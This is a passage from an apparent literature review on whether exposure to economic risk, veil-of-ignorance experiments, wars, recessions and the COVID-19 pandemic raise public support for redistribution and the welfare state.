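Risk affected party loyalty by a similar amount. The same increase lowered the chance of siding with the Republican Party from 39 to 31 per cent, while moving from the lowest income to the 90th percentile raised it from 29 to 38 per cent. By this measure, risk matters about as much as income, and both effects stayed roughly constant when Rehm analysed each year separately.

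Despite the nine-point gap, the two groups have similar views. About four in ten people in the safest occupations support redistribution, and about half of those in risky occupations do not. The question is also an imperfect test of the insurance motive because it mentions neither risk nor benefits. A question about unemployment benefits would be closer to what the simple model describes, and the answers should depend more on people's risk.

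Rueda and Stegmueller (2019), in *Income, Risk and Voting*, used data from Western Europe and the United States to test whether support for redistribution affects how people vote. They separated its effect from the other ways that being poor or insecure influences voting. Poorer people and people in occupations with higher unemployment supported redistribution more, and that support made them more likely to vote for parties that favour it. Rueda and Stegmueller conclude that even when there is demand for more redistribution, countries may redistribute little because of what the parties offer or how the electoral system works. Their data are observational, so the result depends on having accounted for other influences on both attitudes and votes.

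### When the poor and the insecure are different people

Combining income with risk gives four kinds of voter.

| | Safe job | Risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | Pulled two ways: gains from transfers now, needs little insurance | Two reasons to support the welfare state |
| High income | Two reasons to oppose it | Pulled two ways: pays more now, may need help later |

Rehm and colleagues argue that support for the welfare state depends on how many people are poor, have insecure jobs, both, or neither. Suppose 40 of every 100 voters are poor and 40 have insecure jobs. If these are the same 40 people, the other 60 have no personal reason to want generous benefits. If the two groups overlap only by chance, 16 voters are both poor and insecure, 48 are one or the other, and 36 are neither. Then 64 voters have a personal reason to want the benefits, although the numbers of poor and insecure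 voters are the same as before.

The example assumes that either poverty or insecurity is enough to win someone's support. If each added a fixed amount of support, the average would be the same in both countries, and only the gap between the strongest and weakest supporters would differ. Under either assumption, less overlap between poverty and insecurity makes opinion less polarised, but it raises average support only if having one of them increases support by more than half as much as having both.

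Rehm and colleagues tested the argument in 13 rich democracies, using a survey question about whether the government should provide a decent standard of living for the unemployed. They measured overlap as the correlation between people's market income and their risk of unemployment. A correlation of zero would mean that income does not predict risk, and −1 would mean that it predicts risk perfectly, with risk falling as income rises. The correlations ranged from about −0.35 to −0.15, so poorer people tended to have riskier jobs in every country, but this pattern was much stronger in some than in others.

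Where the overlap was weaker, the public supported the unemployed more and was less divided. In the supplement by Rehm and colleagues, the fitted share of people who said that helping the unemployed "definitely should not be" the government's job falls from about 10 per cent to almost zero as the correlation weakens from −0.35 to −0.15. Overlap alone explains nearly half of the variation between countries. The estimate changed little when Rehm and colleagues controlled for national unemployment, income inequality, social spending or the type of unemployment scheme.

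Rehm and colleagues also checked other explanations of why some countries are more generous than others, including ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity, immigration and years of right-wing government. Overlap was still linked to average support after they accounted for each of these, and diversity had no clear relationship with support. This is useful to know because a majority might turn against the poor out of prejudice as well as self-interest. But with only 13 countries, a few unusual cases can strongly influence the result. The evidence was also weaker for a question about whether the government should provide a job for everyone who wants one, because the link between overlap and firm opposition could have been due to chance once they allowed for whether a country had a Scandinavian or a market-oriented welfare state.

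Comparing programmes within one country avoids some of these problems, because respondents share the same culture and institutions. Rehm and colleagues used a new survey of Americans that covered several kinds of economic risk and the government programmes that deal with them. Programmes had more support when the risks they covered were less correlated with income. A correlation weaker by 0.1 went with support for government responsibility about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. For spending on existing programmes, the difference was about 0.45 points. Firm opposition to that spending, however, had no clear relationship with this correlation. Each comparison rests on fewer than 20 data points, and the programmes also differ in ways besides risk, such as whether the public considers the people they help blameless.

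The overlap between low income and high risk can change over time as well as between countries. Rehm's American study found that income and risk have become more closely linked since the 1970s. National unemployment was about 6 per cent in both 1971 and 2002, but the rate was below 2 per cent among teachers, health professionals and lawyers, and above 9 per cent among cleaners, food workers and construction workers. As low pay and insecurity increasingly fell on the same people, fewer voters had conflicting interests over redistribution. Rehm thinks this helps explain why Americans have sorted themselves into two more distinct parties, although politicians also moved apart, and the two trends probably reinforced each other.

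### Following the same people over time

Comparing different people cannot settle whether risk changes support for redistribution, because a roofer may differ from a teacher in upbringing, friends and union membership as well as job security. Panel studies interview the same people repeatedly, so they can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones.

Margalit (2013) followed a national sample of Americans for four years, from before the financial crisis until after it. People who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending. The shift was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, which brought their views closer together. But people who found new work soon returned to roughly their old opinions. Among the public as a whole, support for welfare spending fell during these years. Barnes and Hicks (2015), in *Risk, Recession, and Declining Popular Demand for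 the Welfare State*, try to reconcile the expectation that hard times increase demand for protection with the opposite expectation, that people focus on looking after themselves.

Researchers disagree about how much the recession affected Americans' views of the welfare state. *Public Support for the American Welfare State* (2016) examined economic losses after the crisis and in the 30 years before it, and found that they were strongly linked to those views, contrary to some earlier research. In the Netherlands, Naumann, Buss and Bähr (2016) found in *How Unemployment Experience Affects Support for the Welfare State* that people who lost their jobs wanted more public provision specifically for the unemployed.

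These studies are stronger evidence for present self-interest than for the insurance motive, because someone who has just lost a job needs the money now. If people want redistribution as insurance, their support should rise when a layoff looks likely, before they lose any income. It should also stay somewhat higher after they find new work, because people who have lost one job are more likely to lose another. Margalit found that support faded quickly, which counts against a strong insurance motive, unless a new job makes people feel safer than they are.

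In *How do Economic Circumstances Determine Preferences?*, O'Grady (2019) followed Swiss households over many years. When people's income or risk changed, their views on redistribution changed only slightly, much less than comparisons between people with different incomes or risks would suggest. Either people form these views early in life and keep them, or the comparisons between people partly reflect something other than risk.

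Some newer panel research measures each worker's own risk instead of assigning everyone in an occupation the same number. Two people with the same job title can face quite different risks if, for example, one works for a struggling firm in a declining town or was hired only six months ago by an employer that lays off the newest workers first. This research uses contract type, time in the job and the worker's own sense of insecurity to separate people in secure jobs from those who are likely to lose their jobs and those who already have. Moving to a lower level of risk made a person up to five percentage points less likely to support redistribution. This is closer to a test of the insurance motive because it includes people whose risk changed while they were still employed.

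### How much people dislike risk

People with risky jobs might support a public scheme without disliking risk at all. If a worker has a 12 per cent risk and the scheme's members average 6 per cent, the scheme pays that worker, on average, about $2.10 for every dollar they contribute. That is a good deal even for someone who likes taking risks. To show that people want protection from uncertainty, researchers have to measure how much those people dislike it.

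Gärtner, Mollerstrom and Seim (2017), in *Individual Risk Preferences and the Demand for Redistribution*, studied risk aversion in a representative sample of Swedes. More risk-averse people wanted meaningfully more redistribution. Risk aversion also explained a significant part of the differences in support between men and women and between younger and older people. Earlier studies had used stand-ins for risk aversion, such as running a business or having been unemployed, but these did not capture the same thing.

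In theory, exposure to risk should matter most to people who dislike it. Suppose a worker who earns $40,000 might lose half of it in a given year and can buy full insurance at a premium equal to the average payout. If the chance of the loss doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, the value of the insurance beyond its premium does not change for someone indifferent to risk, rises by about $320 for someone with the logarithmic utility of the simple model, and rises by about $1,200 for someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of three. Surveys that record workers' exposure but not their risk aversion average over all these people, so the estimated effect can be small even if exposure matters a great deal to some workers.

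### Is it really risk?

One objection is that party and ideology predict views on redistribution much better than a person's job does. Some political scientists think that people acquire their political loyalties in childhood and adjust their opinions to fit. The usual reply is that economic interests can shape ideology. If a woman became a Democrat ten years ago because her job was insecure, a study that compares only Democrats with one another will miss part of the effect of her insecurity. For this reason, Rehm treats party loyalty as the sum of a person's views on policy. But the reply is only partly convincing, because ideology has many other sources. People who return to their earlier opinions soon after they find work seem to have a settled outlook that a layoff interrupts.

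People also choose their occupations, which can distort comparisons in either direction. Cautious people, who most want insurance, may pick safe jobs such as teaching or government work, which would make job risk look less important than it is. People from poor families may inherit both left-wing views and insecure work, which would make risk look more important than it is. Adjusting for education and income removes some of this distortion, but probably not all.

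The hardest objection to answer is that the effect shrinks when researchers follow the same people. Part of the shrinkage may come from measurement. Suppose a survey asks workers to rate their own risk, and their answers mix real differences with noise, such as a bad mood on the day of the interview. The estimated effect of risk is then too small, by a factor of

real variation / (real variation + noise)

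If the real variance in job risk between people is 8 units and the variance of the measurement noise is 2, a comparison between people recovers 80 per cent of the true effect. A panel study uses only the changes from one interview to the next. Real risk changes slowly, so if its correlation between interviews is 0.9, the real variance in the changes is only 1.6 units. The noise is independent at each interview, so its variance in the changes doubles to 4, and the panel study recovers only 29 per cent of the true effect. A small panel estimate is therefore weaker evidence against the insurance motive than it looks. It isn't evidence for the motive either, because a small true effect would also produce a small estimate.

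Perceived risk may be a better guide to opinion than the average for an occupation, since voters act on what they believe. Hendren's survey evidence also showed that workers know things about their jobs that occupational averages miss. But people on the left may be gloomier about the economy, in which case their politics would explain their worry instead of the other way round. Comparing each person with their earlier self reduces this problem because it removes any lasting tendency towards gloom.

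### How large the insurance motive is

Having a risky job rather than a safe one probably raises support for redistribution by about five to ten percentage points. Rehm's estimate is near the top of that range, and newer panel estimates are near the bottom. The effect is similar in size to that of income on party loyalty, but much too small to make most people vote according to their risk. Losing a job has a larger but mostly temporary effect, much of which comes from people wanting money when they are short of it.

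In Rehm's data, each extra point of occupational unemployment raises support for redistribution by about three quarters of a percentage point, so a general four-point rise in risk would add roughly three points. That could decide a close vote, but it would not transform public opinion. Who bears the risk may matter more than how much it rises. Rehm and colleagues' results suggest that support is weaker when the extra risk falls on people who are already poor, because better-off voters then have less reason to want redistribution as insurance.

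These figures cover a narrow range of risk. Nine in ten people in Rehm's data were in occupations with unemployment below 12.4 per cent, and most people who lose a job eventually find another. We can't tell from these surveys how voters would respond if AI gave half of them an even chance of permanently losing their earnings. The response might be far larger than the surveys imply, since the loss would be much greater than in an ordinary layoff.

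## Do people share more when they do not know their own position?

Surveys reach people who already have a job, an income and some idea of how safe both are. In an experiment, people can instead choose how to divide money before they learn which share is theirs. If they share more than when they know their position, then not knowing it itself increases support for redistribution.

### What Harsanyi and Rawls predicted

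In papers from 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies, knowing they would have an equal chance of ending up as anyone in the society they picked. Each society is then a gamble, and a rational person compares gambles by their expected utility. Because every position is equally likely, a society's expected utility equals the average utility of its members. Harsanyi concluded that even a selfish person would choose the society with the highest average utility.

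Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people also don't know their odds of ending up in each position, so they can't calculate an average outcome, and their choice binds them for life. Rawls therefore expected them to choose cautiously and protect the worst-off, a rule he called the difference principle. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes this conclusion to pessimism about one's eventual position and to a dislike of both risk and unknown odds.

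The two rules give different answers for the three societies below, each made up of three groups of equal size. The last row shows the certain income that someone with logarithmic utility would value as much as a random place in the society.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | $10,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Middle third | $40,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| Richest third | $100,000 | $72,000 | $36,000 |
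| Average income | $50,000 | $44,000 | $32,000 |
| Equally good certain income | $34,200 | $38,600 | $31,800 |

Rawls's rule selects C, where the poorest do best. Harsanyi's rule selects B if utility is logarithmic, and A if people are indifferent to risk or dislike it only mildly. As dislike of risk grows, Harsanyi's chooser moves towards Rawls. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, the chooser still prefers B, but at three C is better, at $31,500 against $30,100. The chooser would have to be infinitely risk-averse to agree with Rawls in every case, because Rawls's rule rejects any gain to everyone else, however large, if it leaves the poorest a dollar worse off.

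### What groups choose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, asked groups of five students in Canada, the United States and communist Poland to agree on a rule for dividing income. The groups could maximise the lowest income, as Rawls advised, maximise the average, or maximise the average with either a minimum income or a limit on the gap between top and bottom. They usually discussed the rules for about 25 minutes, then voted by secret ballot, and most groups needed unanimity. In most sessions the experimenters then picked an income distribution that satisfied the rule and drew each member's payment from it at random.

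Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, about three quarters chose the highest average income with a floor. Ten chose the highest average with no conditions, and one chose Rawls's rule. The North American groups that wanted a floor set it at a little under $11,000 a year on average, just above the $10,000 poverty line used in the exercise. The Polish groups set theirs near $20,000.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer count this as a defeat for both Rawls and Harsanyi. The vote does go heavily against Rawls, but Harsanyi wanted to maximise average utility, not average income. In the table above, a group that maximises average income subject to a floor of $15,000 would choose society B, and so would a person who follows Harsanyi's principle with logarithmic utility.

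The groups' choice is even closer to an argument by the philosopher Richard Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote. People insure their houses because losing one, with no money to buy another, would be a calamity. The same reasoning supports guaranteeing everyone an acceptable minimum, but not raising that minimum whatever the cost to everyone else.

In their discussions, some students said they wanted a floor so that no one would starve, some because they thought poverty would lead to crime, and some because they wanted to be sure of leaving the room with something. Their votes therefore reflect sympathy and fear of disorder as well as a desire for insurance, much as survey answers do.

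### Caution or concern for others?

Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated the two motives in an experiment with 167 students at the University of Mannheim. Each student decided how much of 12 units of money a giver should hand over to a receiver, who got half a unit for each unit the giver lost. Handing over eight units left both with four. Some students knew that they were the giver. Others chose before learning their role, with an even chance of each, and another student took the other role. A lottery version had the same odds and payments but nobody in the second role, so a student who handed over units could only be insuring against drawing the worse role.

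| Average units handed over | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver who knows the role | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Lottery with nobody else involved | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Veil with another person involved | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

Students behind the veil handed over more than twice as much as givers who knew their role, but students in the lottery, where there was nobody to help, gave up nearly as much. The presence of another person made almost no difference among men but raised the average among women by 1.3 units. Only 14 per cent of students chose the equal split that Rawls's rule requires. The published version, by Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), the same economist under a later name, concludes that many people wanted more equality both to reduce their own risk and out of concern for the other person.

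In an experiment closer to a national tax, Durante and colleagues asked 336 students at Brown University to choose a tax rate for groups whose incomes ran from $0.11 to $100, in the same proportions as American incomes before tax. Everyone in the group got an equal share of the revenue. When chance alone decided who got which income, the students chose an average tax of 49 per cent as outsiders whom it did not affect. They chose about five points more when they belonged to the group but did not know their own income. That increase is a rough measure of the insurance motive, because the students had nothing to gain from the tax they chose as outsiders.

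Durante and colleagues also estimated how much weight the average student gave to each motive across all the choices. The student's own expected income got 81 per cent, the riskiness of that income 15 per cent, the income of the poorest person 3 per cent and the group's total income 1 per cent. Where luck or family background determined incomes, the weight on the poorest rose to 10 per cent. The weight on own income is high partly because the estimate includes rounds in which students already knew what they would earn.

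Bjerk (*In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, 2016) likewise concluded that most people want redistribution as insurance against bad luck. A sizeable minority proposed levels of redistribution that went against their own financial interest, but most of them had little to lose. This minority was larger when participants could talk to one another first.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, came to nearly the opposite view. They ran five online studies with 2,508 people, most of them using a simple game. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of different density, and an AI assistant added to some of the harvests. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the people with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest.

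In four of the five studies, people who did not yet know their own field were more likely to choose help for the worst-placed. The exception was a study that labelled the rules "A" and "B" without describing them in words. People behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about half of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for less than 7 per cent.

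That comparison is biased towards fairness as an explanation. People gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just picked a rule that helps the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair. Risk was measured with a general questionnaire instead. In one study, participants knew that the other three players were computer programs, yet those behind the veil still favoured the worst-placed more often, which concern for the other players' welfare can hardly explain. The participants also had only two rules to choose from, so they could not vote for the floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups wanted.

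Hörisch's design is the better test because its lottery and veil conditions differ only in whether another person is present, and because it measures what people give up rather than what they write. On that evidence, caution accounts for most of the veil's effect. Concern for others adds a smaller amount, which varies widely between people.

### Once people know where they stand

For policy, whether people keep to a choice afterwards matters more than what they choose in ignorance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran 28 sessions in which students went on to work under a rule, correcting spelling mistakes over three rounds. A tax on the higher earners brought everyone else up to an income floor. Before the work, 68 of 105 students ranked the floor first among the four rules, and 66 did so afterwards. Students who had paid the tax were at least as satisfied with the rule as those who had received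 the money.

The floor also did not discourage work. In groups that had chosen their own rule, students who received transfers went from 3.7 corrections in the first round to 5.4 in the last. In groups where the experimenters had imposed a floor, recipients stayed at just over three. Only ten groups had an imposed rule, so a few unusual groups could account for part of the gap. Nobody in these sessions could vote to lower the floor, so taxpayers gave up no money by ranking it first.

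In seven of their 16 sessions, Durante and colleagues had 147 students choose the tax again after learning their rank. Money was at stake, because the students knew the computer might pick their answer and apply it. Students in the top ten places chose an average tax of 21 per cent, and students in the bottom ten chose 83 per cent. Some students still showed concern for others. Nearly a third of those who would have earned most with no tax chose one anyway, and those who had picked high taxes as outsiders still picked higher taxes than others with similar incomes.

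The average tax rose when students learned their rank. Incomes in the experiment were as skewed as American ones, so slightly more than half of the choices came from students who gained from a 100 per cent tax. When risk rather than income is skewed, as among the ten workers, the majority gains from a low tax, so an experiment about income can't show whether a majority would abandon unemployment insurance.

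In the tree-harvesting game, Weidinger and colleagues moved people to a new field and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. They looked only at people who now had a selfish reason to switch. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-placed, 66 per cent of people who had chosen without knowing their field kept the rule, against 30 per cent of people who had known it. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest, about three in ten in each group kept the rule.

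The gap between 66 and 30 per cent probably overstates the veil's effect. People who knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to choose help for the worst-placed, and moving them to a rich field removed that reason. People behind the veil chose the rule without knowing whether it would help them. The two groups therefore contained different kinds of people before anyone moved, so some of the gap would appear even if the veil had no lasting effect on anybody. The second choice was also hypothetical.

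The three experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that people are content to live under a rule they chose without knowing their own position, and are much less likely to choose it again when it costs them money. A scheme that stays in force unless repealed therefore has a better chance of lasting than one that voters must renew after learning their risks.

### Small stakes and imagined veils

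How much insurance people should want depends on the size of the stakes, and students in Mannheim earned about €16 each. Someone with logarithmic utility who thought only about the 12 units in the lottery would hand over six, because in the simple model the best tax equals the chance of the bad outcome, which was one half. Someone who added the 12 units to a year's income would hand over nothing, because the sum is too small to be worth insuring at that price. The students handed over three on average. A layoff can take away most of a household's income, so the insurance motive may be stronger outside the laboratory, but sharing also means giving up far more money.

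Support for Rawls's rule also varies a lot with the set-up. In two of the earlier paid experiments that Hörisch reviews, about a fifth of participants acted in line with the rule. In a third experiment, 52 per cent did. In another, where decisions were unpaid and participation was compulsory, between 65 and 83 per cent did.

People who do not know their own position still have expectations about it, and the tax they choose varies with those expectations. When incomes in the experiment by Durante and colleagues depended on a quiz, a computer game or family background, students guessed their rank before choosing a tax. Half of the guesses were too optimistic and only a fifth were right. Students who expected to come first or second chose an average tax of 3 per cent, while those who expected one of the bottom three places chose 76 per cent. Real voters know their schooling, occupation and health,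 so they have more information about their likely position than the students had. If they are as overconfident as the students were, they will also want less insurance than their true risk justifies.

No experiment with a random draw tests the choice Rawls described, in which people don't know their odds of ending up in each position. Hörisch's students knew that they had a one in two chance of each role, and participants in the random version of the tax experiment could work out that they had a one in 20 chance of each income. Harsanyi assumed equal, known odds like these. The low vote for the difference principle shows that most people who know the odds don't put the worst-off first regardless of what others lose, but it doesn't show what they would do if they didn't know the odds.

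Governments can rarely hide people's positions from them, but they could ask voters to imagine not knowing. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) had people reason behind an imagined veil, then choose as themselves. The exercise made them more likely to choose the option with the greatest total benefit in a philosophical dilemma, a medical one and a question about self-driving cars, and to pick the more effective of two charities for a real donation. The result fits Harsanyi better than Rawls. If one death would save five people, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving under a rule that saves the five.

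However, choosing between two charities does not set a person's own interest against anyone else's. A stronger test came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, to imagine not knowing whether they were young or old and to say which patients should come first. This made people more likely to favour saving younger patients, and it reversed the view of older people, who otherwise opposed putting the young first.

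The older participants still knew their age, and their answers did not decide who got a ventilator. Imagining a veil of ignorance also works only for people who agree to do it, and a voter with a safe job who expects to pay more than they get back has little reason to.

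## Have wars, depressions and pandemics made people more willing to share?

War can endanger even voters with safe jobs. In *Risk-Sharing and Social Justice*, Dryzek and Goodin (1986) argue that the Second World War exposed rich and poor to similar risks, and that this shared uncertainty widened support for the post-war welfare state.

In peacetime, they reason, the insurance motive produces only limited sharing because people know too much about their own risks. Charles Booth, who campaigned for old-age pensions in Britain, wrote in 1892 that if everyone were equally likely to become poor, nobody could complain of losing by paying for a general scheme. But he added that upper-class men found it very hard to ruin themselves, even through vice and folly, while plenty of careful, honest people could barely stay out of the workhouse.

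In Britain, bombing made people's risks more similar. Dryzek and Goodin draw on Richard Titmuss, the historian of wartime social policy, who thought that people who shared danger came to expect the state to look after everyone. Their clearest example is the insurance against war damage to property that Parliament introduced in 1941. Most of it was compulsory, and premiums did not depend on each owner's risk. Suppose a £1,000 house in Coventry had a 4 per cent chance of destruction in a year and one in the rural Lake District had a 0.2 per cent chance. With equal numbers of each in the pool, every owner would pay £21, whereas an insurer that priced by risk would charge £40 in Coventry and £2 in the Lake District.

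One member of Parliament asked why an owner in the Lake District, who was practically safe, should share Coventry's burden. "We are all in the war," another member called out. That reply appeals to solidarity, since the Lake District owner knew the premium was a bad deal. The government also had financial motives. Banks had lent against buildings and needed them to keep their value, and premiums left people with less to spend when too much spending would have raised prices. But neither motive explains why the premiums did not vary with risk, and Dryzek and Goodin think only a change in what people wanted can explain this.

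It is harder to explain why people who shared the risk of bombed houses would also share the risks of illness, unemployment and old age. Fearing bombs in 1941 did not make a banker more likely to lose his job in 1948, so a purely self-interested banker should have lost interest in sharing once the bombing stopped. Dryzek and Goodin's argument requires the wartime attitude to have carried over to these other risks. The timing gives this some support. William Beveridge published his plan for a single national insurance scheme in 1942, and the wartime government expanded pensions and school meals, which did little to help win the war.

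Dryzek and Goodin also compared countries, using social security spending in 1933, before the war, and in 1949, after the worst of the disruption had passed. Spending grew more in countries that had faced more wartime uncertainty. Their index of uncertainty was based partly on how long a country spent fighting or as a battlefield. On this measure, neutral countries scored zero, Denmark, which Germany occupied within days, scored very low, and Britain and Japan scored very high. The index therefore treats life under occupation as free of uncertainty, which is hard to accept. They left occupation out partly because including it would have made nearly all the countries in the war look alike.

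### When the better-off wanted to join

In *The Politics of Social Solidarity* (1990), the historian Peter Baldwin explains the same reforms by self-interest rather than a greater willingness to share. He examined Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Sweden between 1875 and 1975 and asked which groups expected to gain from a common scheme. Danish farmers backed pensions paid for out of general taxes in 1891 because this moved the cost of supporting the old off their land and on to consumers. After the Second World War, many middle-class people in Britain and Sweden gained from universal pensions because earlier schemes had excluded them as too well off. They joined for their own protection, and poorer people benefited as a result.

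French shopkeepers, craftsmen and professionals had also lived through invasion and occupation, yet they refused to join the general scheme that reformers proposed after 1945. They thought they would be paying for wage earners, so they obtained separate pension funds. By the 1970s their numbers had shrunk, leaving too few contributors for each pensioner, and they wanted wage earners to share the cost. They now expected to gain more from a shared scheme, although their experience of the war was the same as before. Baldwin's account therefore fits the French case much better than Dryzek and Goodin's does.

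In both accounts, support depends on what people expect to need. They differ over whether a danger everyone faces can make people share risks that remain unequal, and the French shopkeepers are evidence that it often can't.

### Conscription, organised workers and tax revenue

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of twenty countries over two centuries, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that governments raised top tax rates most when they fought wars with mass armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 15 per cent in 1916 to 77 per cent in 1918. They explain the increases by an argument about fairness. The state was forcing ordinary men to risk their lives while owners of capital stayed at home and often profited from the war, so heavier taxes on the rich were compensation. This argument doesn't require the rich to feel endangered, and it loses its force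 when governments fight with small professional armies.

In *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983), the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi credited the welfare state to organised workers. Employers have capital, he argued, but workers need unions and parties to make use of their numbers. On this view, welfare states are generous where unions are strong and left-wing parties govern for long periods. Other scholars stress the fear of revolt.

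The state's capacity to tax and spend may matter too. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued in 1961 that wars get people used to higher taxes, and that governments keep much of the extra revenue afterwards and find new uses for it. Inspecting recruits and evacuees can also reveal poverty and ill health that officials had overlooked.

These explanations predict different things, and each has at least one case that it fits badly.

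| Explanation | Where sharing should grow most | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Countries where the fighting lasted longest | Sweden, which was neutral but became very generous |
| Interests of the better-off | Countries whose middle classes expect to gain by joining | War-damage insurance, in which safe owners subsidised endangered ones |
| Compensation for conscription | Countries with mass armies, mostly through taxes on the rich | Beveridge's plan, which charged rich and poor the same flat contribution |
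| Organised workers | Countries with strong unions and left-wing governments | Britain in 1942, under a Conservative prime minister, though Labour shared power |
| Tax revenue | Countries with high taxes left over after a war | British pensions and school meals, which grew during the war |

Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from countries that had one of the causes without the others. Sweden's history supports Korpi's explanation, since Social Democrats led its governments almost continuously from 1932 to 1976. The United States had a mass army but almost no fighting on its mainland. It raised its top tax rate to 94 per cent in 1944 and gave veterans generous help with education and housing, but it did not create universal health insurance. That outcome is consistent with compensation for conscription, the lack of shared danger and the weakness of the American left.

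Year-by-year figures would test whether social spending rose because governments had spare tax money. A rise after the war would point to that explanation, while a rise during the war would point to public demand. For Britain, Peacock and Wiseman's series shows much higher social spending in 1950 than in 1938, but it has no figures for most of the years in between.

The best evidence on individuals comes from the American draft lottery for the Vietnam War, which was based on birthdays, so men with high and low numbers were otherwise alike. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2019) concluded that the draft apparently had no long-term effects on political attitudes. This counts against the idea that personal danger permanently changes a person's politics, but it doesn't test whether a danger that everyone faces changes what a whole country regards as fair.

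### Coming of age in a recession

Economic crises also spread risk more widely. Dryzek and Goodin accept that the Great Depression created uncertainty similar to that of the war, and that the two effects are hard to separate. Americans who formed their political views during the Depression later supported the Great Society, the anti-poverty and health programmes of the 1960s.

Young people may respond most to a crisis because they have fewer years of experience to weigh against it. If people judge the economy by the years they remember, a two-year slump is a fifth of the evidence for someone with ten years of memories and a twenty-fifth for someone with fifty. *Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2014) appeared to confirm this with surveys from the United States and 37 other countries. People who had experienced a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were more likely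 to believe for the rest of their lives that success depends on luck, and to want more redistribution.

The Review of Economic Studies retracted the article in January 2023. The authors and the journal's editors could not reproduce the results, probably because of a coding error, and a new analysis of very similar data did not support them. However, *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession* (Bietenbeck and Thiemann, 2023) reproduced the redistribution results in both main surveys and found the same pattern in a third. Its results for the other outcomes were less clear. The claim that recessions make young people want more redistribution is therefore still plausible, but the original paper is no longer evidence for it.

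The same generations may also be less generous. *Recession experiences during early adulthood shape prosocial attitudes later in life* (Bietenbeck, Sunde and Thiemann, 2025) used survey answers from about 64,000 people in 74 countries, on questions that experiments had shown to predict behaviour. People who had lived through a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were less willing to help others later in life, an effect found mostly among men. If both results hold, hard times in youth make people want more protection without making them kinder, as the insurance motive would predict.

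In *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2025) reviewed research on recessions, inflation and import competition, and concluded that bad economic shocks generally move opinion to the right. Someone can want better unemployment benefits and still vote for a right-wing party because it promises to keep out imports or immigrants. Friedman and Iversen expected this kind of response where people fear losing their place in a very unequal society.

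### What the pandemic did to opinion

COVID-19 is the best recent test because researchers had interviewed people before it began and could interview the same people again. In 2020 it threatened the incomes of many well-paid workers whom ordinary recessions spare, nobody could blame them for their losses, and governments paid the wages of millions of workers. Goerres and Vail (2024) compare the pandemic with wars that transformed solidarity and the role of the state.

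In the United States, people more exposed to the COVID-19 pandemic were more likely to support expanding the safety net. *Experience of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Support for Safety-Net Expansion* (Rees-Jones, D'Attoma and colleagues, 2022) combined repeated surveys with local infection and unemployment figures, and adjusted for people's earlier political views. People in counties hit one standard deviation harder (a typical distance from the average) were 4.1 percentage points more likely to support expanding unemployment insurance and 3.6 points more likely to support expanding public health care. An equivalent rise in a person's own sense of risk went with an increase of about two points in support for each policy. Local hardship could raise support through sympathy as well as fear.

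Those differences are much smaller than the differences between parties. *Morbid Polarization* found that Republicans and Democrats moved further apart over the first six months of the pandemic on how the government should respond, with Democrats favouring welfare measures. It also found that exposure to the virus made little difference to this gap.

The largest test was in Britain, where Blumenau, Hicks and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Negative*, used a panel of more than 30,000 people, many of whom had answered the same questions since 2014. The researchers asked whether the government should make incomes more equal, whether it should raise taxes to spend more on health and social services, and whether it should provide a job for everyone who wants one. Support for redistribution did not rise during 2020. Support for higher taxes and spending fell slightly, while support for guaranteed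 jobs rose slightly, then partly fell back by September.

By then about a quarter of the sample lived in households that had received government support, often through the furlough scheme, which paid 80 per cent of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. These people, and people who had lost work, raised their estimates of how likely they were to become poor or unemployed by as much as half a standard deviation. But support for redistribution among people who had received help rose by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

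This result is worse for the insurance motive than the small effects in earlier panel studies, which noisy measures of risk could partly explain, because here perceived risk rose a great deal and demand for redistribution hardly changed. One possible reason is that the questions covered the next 12 months, and people may not want permanent insurance against a temporary danger. Another is that the furlough scheme had already protected people. The question about equal incomes also has little to do with insurance, whereas Rees-Jones and colleagues asked about particular programmes.

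Evidence on unemployment benefits supports this last explanation. *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (2024) followed German workers and found that support for protecting the unemployed rose generally at the start of the pandemic, but much more among people who lost their jobs. Workers on furlough or similar schemes answered much like people who had kept working, and surveys in France, Italy and Britain showed the same pattern. The OECD (2021) found that households that had lost jobs were more willing to pay tax for better social protection.

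Ares, Bürgisser and Häusermann (2021), in *Attitudinal polarization towards the redistributive role of the state*, interviewed about 2,200 people in Germany, Sweden and Spain in late 2018 and again in June 2020, a few months into the pandemic. How much redistribution people wanted stayed almost the same, and left and right did not move further apart on it. In 2018 people's politics had little bearing on how effective they thought the state was, but by 2020 the left rated it clearly higher than the right did. Respondents of every political leaning also became more likely to think that higher benefits for some would mean lower benefits for others.

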